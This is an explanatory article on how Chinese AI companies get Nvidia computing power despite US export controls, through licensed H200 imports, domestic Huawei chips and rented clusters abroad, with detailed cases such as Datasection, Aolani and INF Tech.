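# Renting Nvidia chips abroad or building with Huawei: how Chinese AI firms get computing power

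## Why can't Chinese AI firms simply buy Nvidia's best chips?

Since 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of Nvidia's best chips, which are also the best available for building large AI models. Chinese companies that build these models are short of computing power, and they have found two main ways around the shortage. They rent Nvidia chips in data centers in other countries, and they fill data centers at home with chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. In September 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was reported to be planning a very large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against the rentals. The House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

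Renting Nvidia chips abroad and building with Huawei matter mainly because Chinese firms can't order Nvidia's newest chips for delivery in China. The Chinese government is now part of the reason they can't.

### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Thousands of the individual multiplications can run at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units is much faster than an ordinary processor. Its performance depends just as much on how quickly it can get the numbers from memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory beside the processor. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time because they have no numbers to multiply.

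Training is the computation that produces a model. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The chips must read the weights from memory again for each new word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more for inference than arithmetic speed.

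One or a few servers can handle an inference request, but training a large model takes a cluster, which is many AI chips networked to work on one job. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

Companies give the size of a data center in megawatts because its electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can run roughly 10,000 such servers, or 80,000 chips, minus whatever the cooling takes. Owners can replace the chips every few years, while the grid connection and cooling plant take a long time to build and remain in place. A megawatt figure gives only the maximum number of chips, and two sites with the same power supply can differ severalfold in computing power if one has better chips.

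### US limits from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It usually requires companies to apply for a license before shipping a controlled product. For these chips, BIS added a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse applications by default, so the license requirement works as a ban in practice.

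In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the export to China of the A100 and the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips, according to Asia Times. The rule covered only chips that crossed two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which did AI arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the administration extended the controls to those two chips and dropped the link-speed test, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip.

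That left mainly a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 rule barred data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and set lower limits, one of them starting at 2,400, for chips that pack a lot of arithmetic into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under that lower limit.

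The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. This made it poor for training but good for inference, and Chinese firms bought it in large numbers. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, this time because of its memory and link speeds. Sales stopped at once, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration reversed its decision, and in August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

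### The H200 rule of January 2026

The next, much bigger change came in 2025, when Donald Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as Nvidia's H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, but it has more and faster memory.

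The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, put the decision into law. Applications to ship chips from the United States to users in China or Macau now get case-by-case review instead of presumed denial if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The MI325X, from Nvidia's American rival AMD, only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 one.

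Case-by-case review gives nobody a right to a license, and an application gets even that only if the exporter meets a long list of conditions:

- The United States must have enough of the chip. Exports may not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total computing power of that model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the model went on sale.
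- No military, military-intelligence or weapons user may receive the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer must have procedures for checking who its own customers are.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to any user missing from the license application, unless BIS agrees.
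- The exporter must describe the physical security of the site.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no stake in the deal, must test samples from every shipment on American soil.

The last condition subjects H200s sold to China to a 25% US tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before going to China, and the tariff applies when they enter. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government takes its share on import.

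The 50% condition also ends the practice of designing chips only for China, which produced the H800 and the H20. Such a chip has no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. The policy covers only models that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia cannot use it to export a cut-down version of a newer chip.

Chips above the two thresholds remain under presumed denial. These include Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Blackwell's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Presumed denial also still applies to any sale to a Chinese-owned company outside China, even of H200s. On paper, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in a data center of its own in Singapore.

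### Beijing's own restrictions

Asia Times reports that Chinese officials asked the large technology companies to consider domestic chips before the H200. Many people had expected the government to welcome the H200.

The pressure had begun by July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, just after Washington allowed sales of the chip to China again. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The ban doesn't cover private companies that pay for their own data centers, but they still face informal pressure.

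Beijing has reasons to withhold import approval. Each Nvidia order is revenue that Huawei does not get, and engineers who write for Nvidia's software have less reason to learn Huawei's. Supply from the United States is also unreliable. Washington stopped sales of the H20, then restored them within about three months. But Chinese companies still need Nvidia's chips because domestic ones have yet to match the H200, especially in training, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

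The compromise that emerged in 2026 treats training and inference differently. The same story cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The permits might cover fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, officials wanted the firms to prioritize Chinese processors.

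Beijing also restricts where the chips can be installed. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that means Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough power for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, half a million H200s would need more than 600 megawatts, not counting cooling.

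### How many H200s have arrived

American approvals have run far ahead of deliveries. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's normally confidential licensing records, after its chairman, Brian Mast, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives figures for four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military.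 Tencent's figure is well above the limit of 100,000 per company that James gave, so that limit was either wrong or not firm.

An approval only permits a shipment, and the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In the following weeks ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizable deliveries, about 10,000 H200s each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and smaller numbers had come in through intermediaries. There is no official count, but if "several"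 means three to six companies, approved deliveries to the mainland total between 30,000 and 60,000 chips, a small fraction of what Washington had licensed.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Assuming a plausible price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, that would pay for 80,000 to 100,000 chips. A stock of 600,000 would have cost at least $15 billion, and Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July unlikely. Perhaps Nvidia billed most of the chips to server makers in other countries and did not count them as sales to China, or perhaps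 the stockpile is smaller than the two people believed. The claim that Beijing is holding up a large number of chips seems well supported, but the figure of 600,000 is less certain.

Kress also said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, US law still allows export licenses for the H200 and Beijing lets in small lots for training, but Nvidia has no plans to send more.

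Chinese firms have meanwhile tried to buy chips that Nvidia can sell them more freely. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card complies with the export limits and is weaker than the H200. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

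Prices on the unofficial market suggest how short supply is. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with the barred Blackwell chips.

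## How does a Chinese company rent Nvidia chips abroad?

In an overseas rental, a foreign company owns the servers and keeps them in a data center in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, and the Chinese company's engineers use them over the internet. These rentals were legal until November 2026 because US export rules restricted shipping the chips but not using them remotely.

### Who buys, owns and hosts the chips

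Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to manufacturers that build them into servers. The company that rents out the computing power, called the operator, buys the servers from them. One operator, Datasection, a small Tokyo-listed company that used to specialize in data analytics and marketing services, has ordered servers from Giga Computing, Inventec and Compal, all in Taiwan.

An operator doesn't need its own building. Datasection plans to put its Sydney servers in SYD1, a data center owned by the property trust DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, according to W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). In this kind of arrangement, the building's owner provides floor space, electricity and cooling, and the operator provides the equipment in the cabinets.

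Some deals also have a middleman. Datasection deals with its main customer only through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo cloud company founded in 2022 with capital of ¥10 million, or about $70,000. NowNaw's director, Reika Omi, holds 90% of the shares, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025). NowNaw also develops the software Datasection uses to manage large clusters.

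The tenant leaves ownership to another company because the US license requirement has also covered Chinese-owned companies abroad since November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. The requirement does not cover a Japanese or Indonesian operator with no Chinese parent.

The tenant often helps to pay for the chips, though. Datasection had total assets of ¥4.6 billion (about $30 million) in March 2025, and four months later it agreed to buy servers for $272 million, a price given by MEXC. It could do this only because it expected a large customer. For a later $521 million purchase of 10,000 chips, it planned to raise 29% of the money from the customer's advance payments, 59% from loans and 12% from issuing shares, according to its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025).

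Data center operators usually buy the chips, and get the customer's final commitment, when the building is close to completion, according to the rating agency Fitch, quoted in 信報財經新聞's *美國收緊晶片管制 惠譽:拖累亞洲數據中心投資*. Doubt about the chips or the customer at that stage can leave the operator with an expensive building and no computing power to sell.

### Forms of contract

The simplest way is to use an ordinary cloud service. The customer opens an account, picks a type of server and pays for the hours it uses. The operator can give the server to another customer as soon as the first has finished. This suits experiments, small training runs and inference for a modest number of users. It works poorly for training a large model, because few operators keep thousands of networked chips idle in case someone wants them.

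A company that wants to train large models therefore usually rents a dedicated cluster, which the operator builds for it alone. The tenant pays a fixed fee for the whole cluster, regardless of how much it uses the chips, and has a say in the design. Datasection's customer in Sydney agreed to pay a one-off $74 million to have a cluster configured for its exclusive use, including the design of the network and security, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025).

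Datasection's contracts last three years, and Datasection, but not the customer, has the right to extend them by another two. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. That is a long time to be tied to one chip, since Nvidia releases a faster one about every year.

In the third arrangement, colocation, a company puts its own cabinets in someone else's data center and rents only the space, power and cooling. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms get access to high-end Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia both this way and by buying computing power. But if a Chinese firm's cabinets in Malaysia contain B200s, either another company owns the chips, the firm has a US license, or somebody has broken US law. A tenant can colocate storage, network equipment and weaker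 chips near the cluster it rents without these complications.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, came to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, and Aivres sold 32 racks of them for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, as PC Gamer recounts. Indosat had already found INF Tech as a customer when it bought the racks.

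The 32 racks are GB200s, each with 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat paid the $100 million for the hardware, and INF Tech's rent is separate. The machines are in Indonesia and INF Tech uses them remotely, so PC Gamer is wrong to write that the chips made their way to China. Tom's Hardware correctly describes them as operated by a company in Jakarta.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

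Tan thinks that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune an advanced model (adjust a finished one for a particular use) but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This is fair for the largest models of 2026, but not for all new models. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, each with less than half the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell chip. INF Tech could train a model of that size in Indonesia, and a startup in finance and health may not need a bigger one.

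It is unclear whether INF Tech still uses the racks. Indosat is now involved in much larger projects. Fortune (2026) reported in August that its Qatari parent, Ooredoo Group, was leading an investment in Zankore, a new Indonesian company that will rent out Nvidia chips, with backing from Nvidia, Nokia and Indosat. Zankore wants to contract one gigawatt of capacity within three years and already has customers for about 200 megawatts, planned for the first half of 2027. By comparison, INF Tech's 32 racks need roughly 4 megawatts.

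### Tencent and Datasection

According to Wccftech, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had access to B200 chips through Datasection under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's, citing a person familiar with the matter, also named Tencent. Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied the reports, and in its filings it describes the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers".

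In July 2025 Datasection signed a contract for 5,000 B200s in Osaka at $406 million over three years. In October it signed another for a cluster in Sydney at $800 million over three years. The total of $1.206 billion fits the amount the Financial Times reported, so the newspaper was almost certainly writing about these two contracts. Tan dates the deal to December, which is when it became public, and describes it as 15,000 B200s, but both orders have since changed to the B300, a faster Blackwell chip.

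For Osaka, the price is about $3.10 per chip per hour, around the clock. In December 2025, Datasection and the customer raised the Sydney fee to $297 million a year because of the change to B300s. For 10,000 chips, that is about $3.40 per chip per hour, or $3.70 with the $74 million for setup spread over three years. Over those three years, the customer would pay $965 million to use servers that cost Datasection $521 million. From the difference, Datasection has to pay for space in SYD1, electricity, interest and maintenance. It will still own the chips at the end, but they will be worth much less.

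#### What became of the clusters

By the summer of 2026, little of this had gone to plan. The first servers for Osaka came in August 2025 (Datasection, *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived*, 2025), and Datasection had expected to book revenue from September. But by May 2026 it had taken only 48 servers, holding 384 chips, out of 625, and it planned to use even those elsewhere. The customer had asked for a faster connection, so Datasection moved the site from Osaka to Inzai, near Tokyo. It also ordered 5,080 B300s from Compal for $325 million (Datasection, *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets*, 2026). $252 million of the original purchase from Giga Computing remained unpaid, and the two companies were discussing what to do about it.

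Datasection (2026) announced that the B300s began to arrive in Inzai in July. The Sydney site was due to open in March, but its opening was delayed to July and then further. In mid-August, Datasection told investors in its *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter* (2026) that full operation would start later than planned at Inzai, Sydney and a third site in Thailand.

Datasection had blamed the earlier delay in Sydney on late deliveries of materials and equipment. A shortage of money may also have contributed. At the end of March 2026 the company had ¥397 million (about $2.5 million) in cash, according to its *Annual Securities Report* (2026). By then it had signed for more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers in Sydney alone. In May it was negotiating with an unnamed investment firm for $500 million to $1 billion.

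#### The third order

Datasection was already earning a lot from AI, although neither of the two announced clusters was running. Its sales rose from ¥2.9 billion to ¥33.6 billion in the year to March 2026, and ¥30.5 billion of that came through NowNaw. The money came from a third order, which Datasection had served since September 2025 with chips that belonged to other companies.

By 18 May, Datasection said its fleet had more than 20,000 chips. W.Media reports that they are in Japan, Australia and Thailand, which is hard to reconcile with the delays at all three sites. Datasection can't have owned most of them, because its total assets at the end of March were ¥28.6 billion, about a third of the price of the 10,000 B300s for Sydney.

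This may explain how Tencent could have had access to B200s in December 2025, when Datasection had received so few. If Tencent was also the customer behind the third order, it was probably using another company's chips, with Datasection and NowNaw as go-betweens.

In August 2026 Datasection announced that the contract for this order had ended, backdated to 1 April. It had expected ¥79.9 billion from the order in the current financial year, about half of its forecast sales, but got a single payment of $35 million for "project structuring and referral". The referral fee suggests that the customer kept renting and now deals directly with the owner of the chips, but Datasection gave no reason beyond "various circumstances".

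The $1.2 billion is therefore what the customer agreed to pay for two clusters, neither of which was fully operating in August 2026. It doesn't measure how much computing power Tencent has had. The third order probably had more chips than both clusters combined, and the December reports did not mention it as a separate contract.

#### An operator with one customer

Datasection's near-total dependence on one customer is now also a problem with its supplier. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the same limit as a requirement that 51% of revenue come from outside China. If that customer is Tencent, Datasection was far over the limit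 in its last financial year.

Fitch sees few good options for operators that lose Chinese tenants. They can resell the capacity to others at a discount, offer a slower service, or keep using their current Nvidia chips without adding newer ones. Each would probably reduce their income, and they would still have to repay the loans on their servers.

### How the data and the model travel

Engineers in China use a rented cluster in Malaysia much as they would use one in the next building. They log in over an encrypted connection and submit a job, which specifies the program to run, the location of its data and the number of chips it needs. Scheduling software starts the job on available servers. The cluster periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, so that if a chip breaks, the team loses hours of work rather than weeks. On-site technicians replace the broken parts.

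The distance hardly slows training. A signal takes a fraction of a second to get from China to Malaysia and back, but only commands, progress reports and files have to make that trip. The chips constantly exchange results with one another inside the same building.

A text collection for training a large model might take up 60 terabytes, which would take five or six days to send at one gigabit per second. Images and video can run to petabytes, and each petabyte would take three months at that speed. Faster connections exist, but flying the data over on hard drives is sometimes quicker. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, according to Asia Times. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. With the usual eight chips per server, that would be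 about 2,400 chips, close to INF Tech's number.

The finished model is much smaller than the data. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send to China at one gigabit per second. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese company can't import the chips but can export its data, train the model abroad and bring the model back. He has an interest in this trade because he also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centers in Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor.

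### Training abroad and running the model at home

The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their most advanced models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. The companies can then run the finished models in China, increasingly on chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

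Using the scarce Nvidia chips for training puts them where they make the most difference. In training, weak links between chips or immature software hold up the entire job, whereas a company can spread inference over many small, independent groups of chips. It can make up for slower chips by using more of them, provided that each group has enough memory for the model. Engineers first have to adapt the model to the Chinese chips. Running inference in China also gives Chinese users shorter waits, and it suits Beijing, which wants companies to use domestic chips for this work.

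On 18 November 2026, Tencent said that the new US rule would not have a material effect on its cloud revenue but might slow the development of its next models, according to *騰訊稱新晶片限制不影響雲端收入，或減慢模型訓練* (陳, 2026). This is consistent with Tencent using rented chips mostly for training and selling its cloud services mostly from other machines.

The split isn't perfect. Datasection's customer wanted the Japanese cluster to be in Inzai to reduce network delay, which matters little for training. Inzai is close to Tokyo and its network connections, so the customer may have wanted to use the cluster to serve users in Japan as well as for training.

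### What has to stay in China

Chinese data law limits what a company can do on a cluster it rents abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that private data can't leave China, so any training on Chinese users' data has to happen inside the country, even if the company developed the original model abroad.

The law is less absolute than this, but its effect on a large company is similar. Under the main statute, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends the personal information of more than a million people abroad within one year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people. China's internet regulator set these thresholds in March 2024. Smaller transfers need only a standard contract or a certification, and the smallest are exempt. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance each have hundreds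 of millions of users in China, so almost any useful collection of their chats or searches would need the assessment.

A separate category, "important data", needs an assessment however many people it concerns. It covers data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. These rules also apply if a company keeps the files in China and lets a cluster in Malaysia read them, because the regulator counts that as a transfer abroad.

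The limits have the least effect on the first and largest stage of training, which uses mostly public web pages, books and computer code that a company can often collect outside China. They apply mainly to the later stages, when a company improves its model with records of how people use it. Data that a company collects abroad about foreign users can generally stay abroad, so a company with many foreign users has more data to use on a rented cluster than one whose users are all in China.

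The rules could seriously constrain a firm like INF Tech, because the most valuable data in finance and health is also the most sensitive. The firm could remove everything that identifies a person, since properly anonymized data falls outside the privacy law, but some of that data might still count as "important" data. If it can't send data abroad, it has to train on that data using chips inside China. The big internet companies need training chips at home for the same reason, even if they rent tens of thousands abroad. Training on such data is one use for the small lots of H200s that Beijing lets in.

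## Which companies rent, in which countries, and how much?

ByteDance probably rents more Nvidia chips abroad than any other Chinese company, and most of those that reporters have traced are in Malaysia. Alibaba, Tencent and several startups also rent chips abroad. No company or government publishes a total, but two estimates from the first half of 2026 put it at roughly 0.7 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses chips' arithmetic speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. The chips in China amount to perhaps 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

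Most details about individual tenants come from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously. Company filings cover only a few deals, and the most detailed filings, Datasection's, leave out the customer's name.

### From American clouds to Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could rent the restricted chips from American companies well before the Southeast Asian deals became news. In 2024 The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese customers, including AI startups, Nvidia servers outside China. Many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia did the same. Microsoft's offer included A100s and H100s, according to heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft*, which cites Microsoft employees who spoke to The Information. Neither Microsoft nor Google's parent company had replied to questions, but one source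 said Google was confident it complied with the export rules.

Some of this computing took place in the United States. Two people told The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, an American software and cloud company. State-owned China Telecom had looked for a similar deal with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States.

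At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. It is less clear how many of them got it.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Two people with direct knowledge told the newspaper that training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, according to OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Operators in Singapore also told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since then, Tom's Hardware writes.

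Accounts of the report differ on which chips the companies use. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says they use H20s, while Tom's Hardware refers to A100- and H100-class chips. Semafor is probably wrong, because a company renting in Malaysia could get chips much better suited to training.

By August 2026 Washington was trying to close what CNBC, in a headline, called "a crucial loophole". The Hoover Institution lists the CNBC report under 19 August.

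### ByteDance's clusters in Malaysia

ByteDance's best-documented rental is from Aolani Cloud. Aolani has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder, which cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

The Journal reported that ByteDance and Aolani were planning a far larger deployment in Malaysia, with about 500 Blackwell systems. Each is a rack of 72 B200 chips, for a total of 36,000. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. A B200 does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. If each rack draws as much power as INF Tech's racks in Indonesia, the cluster would need a little over 60 megawatts.

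Reuters could not immediately verify these numbers, which come from people familiar with the plan (*China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*). An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company then operated with about $100 million worth of hardware, so the plan would have made it about 25 times larger. Aolani buys its servers from Aivres, which also sold INF Tech's racks to Indosat.

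The companies did not dispute that they were doing business. Aolani said that it followed all export rules and that ByteDance would be only one of many customers, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia said it had no objection and considered the deal legal. The relationship is therefore well established, but it is unclear whether all 36,000 chips were ever installed.

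ByteDance wanted the cluster partly for research outside China and partly to serve customers in other countries. It earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Some of the chips it rents would be running products for foreign users, so not all of them should be counted as training capacity for Chinese models.

The cost of the Aolani hardware is also modest by ByteDance's standards. The company planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed sales to China, up from about $12 billion in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

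#### Oracle's cluster in Johor

ByteDance's rentals from Oracle seem to be much bigger. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, a June 2025 report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), names ByteDance, alongside OpenAI, as a driver of Oracle's cloud growth. The main site is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

No filing gives the number of chips there. A rough forecast for the summer of 2026 was about 250,000 B300-equivalents, nearly seven times the planned Aolani cluster. That many would need more than 400 megawatts at INF Tech's power draw per chip. The site would be comparable in size to the campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with room for over 300,000 B300-equivalents. The forecast could easily be off by a factor of two, and every estimate of the total depends heavily on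 it.

### Alibaba and the smaller developers

The size of Alibaba's rentals is harder to estimate. The Financial Times named it along with ByteDance, and the Qwen models it reportedly trains abroad are among China's best, but no chip count or contract value is public. The Carnegie Endowment also mentions Alibaba's use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia but gives no number.

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released a model called Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 that drew attention as a cheaper and comparably capable alternative to Claude and ChatGPT. The company rented capacity from several cloud providers to develop it and was looking for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model, according to Semafor, citing The Information. ByteDance and Tencent rent dedicated clusters, but a startup that can't commit to tens of thousands of chips for three years has to use whatever capacity is available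 and move its work between sites with different equipment.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, but the company, Alibaba and the US government disagree about which ones, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*. It is therefore unclear how much of the training used chips rented abroad. The model is evidence that a startup can get enough Nvidia computing power from several suppliers, but weaker evidence about where those suppliers are.

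There is even less reporting on Zhipu, another Beijing developer. Ben's Bites' *Chinese AI companies seek to rent compute in Southeast Asia* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and that Zhipu and Alibaba had warned of a widening gap with the United States. This doesn't establish that Zhipu has a rental contract.

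Chinese companies would struggle to rent Rubin chips abroad even where it was legal, because better-funded American companies are first in line. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese tenants to face small allocations, queues and little freedom to customize the systems, while the big American cloud companies can reserve huge clusters and tune their software to the new chips.

### Where the chips are

The table lists the rentals whose tenant or chip count is public. "Hardware" is what the servers cost the operator, not the rent.

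| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | Perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents | Not public | Outside estimates |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned | Over $2.5 billion (hardware) | Anonymous sources; Aolani acknowledges ByteDance as a customer |
| Tencent, reportedly | Datasection, Japan and Australia | About 15,000 Blackwell chips ordered | $1.2 billion over three years as first signed | Filings for the contracts; anonymous sources for the tenant |
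| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | About $100 million (hardware) | Wall Street Journal investigation |
| Alibaba | Unnamed operators, Southeast Asia | Unknown | Unknown | Anonymous sources |
| Moonshot | Several cloud providers | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports |

Malaysia is by far the leading location for these rentals. It has both known ByteDance sites, and the four engineers who carried hard drives abroad in 2025 flew there. Many operators have their offices in Singapore, but the city is short of land and electricity, and it stopped approving new data centers for about three years from 2019. Much of the construction moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia.

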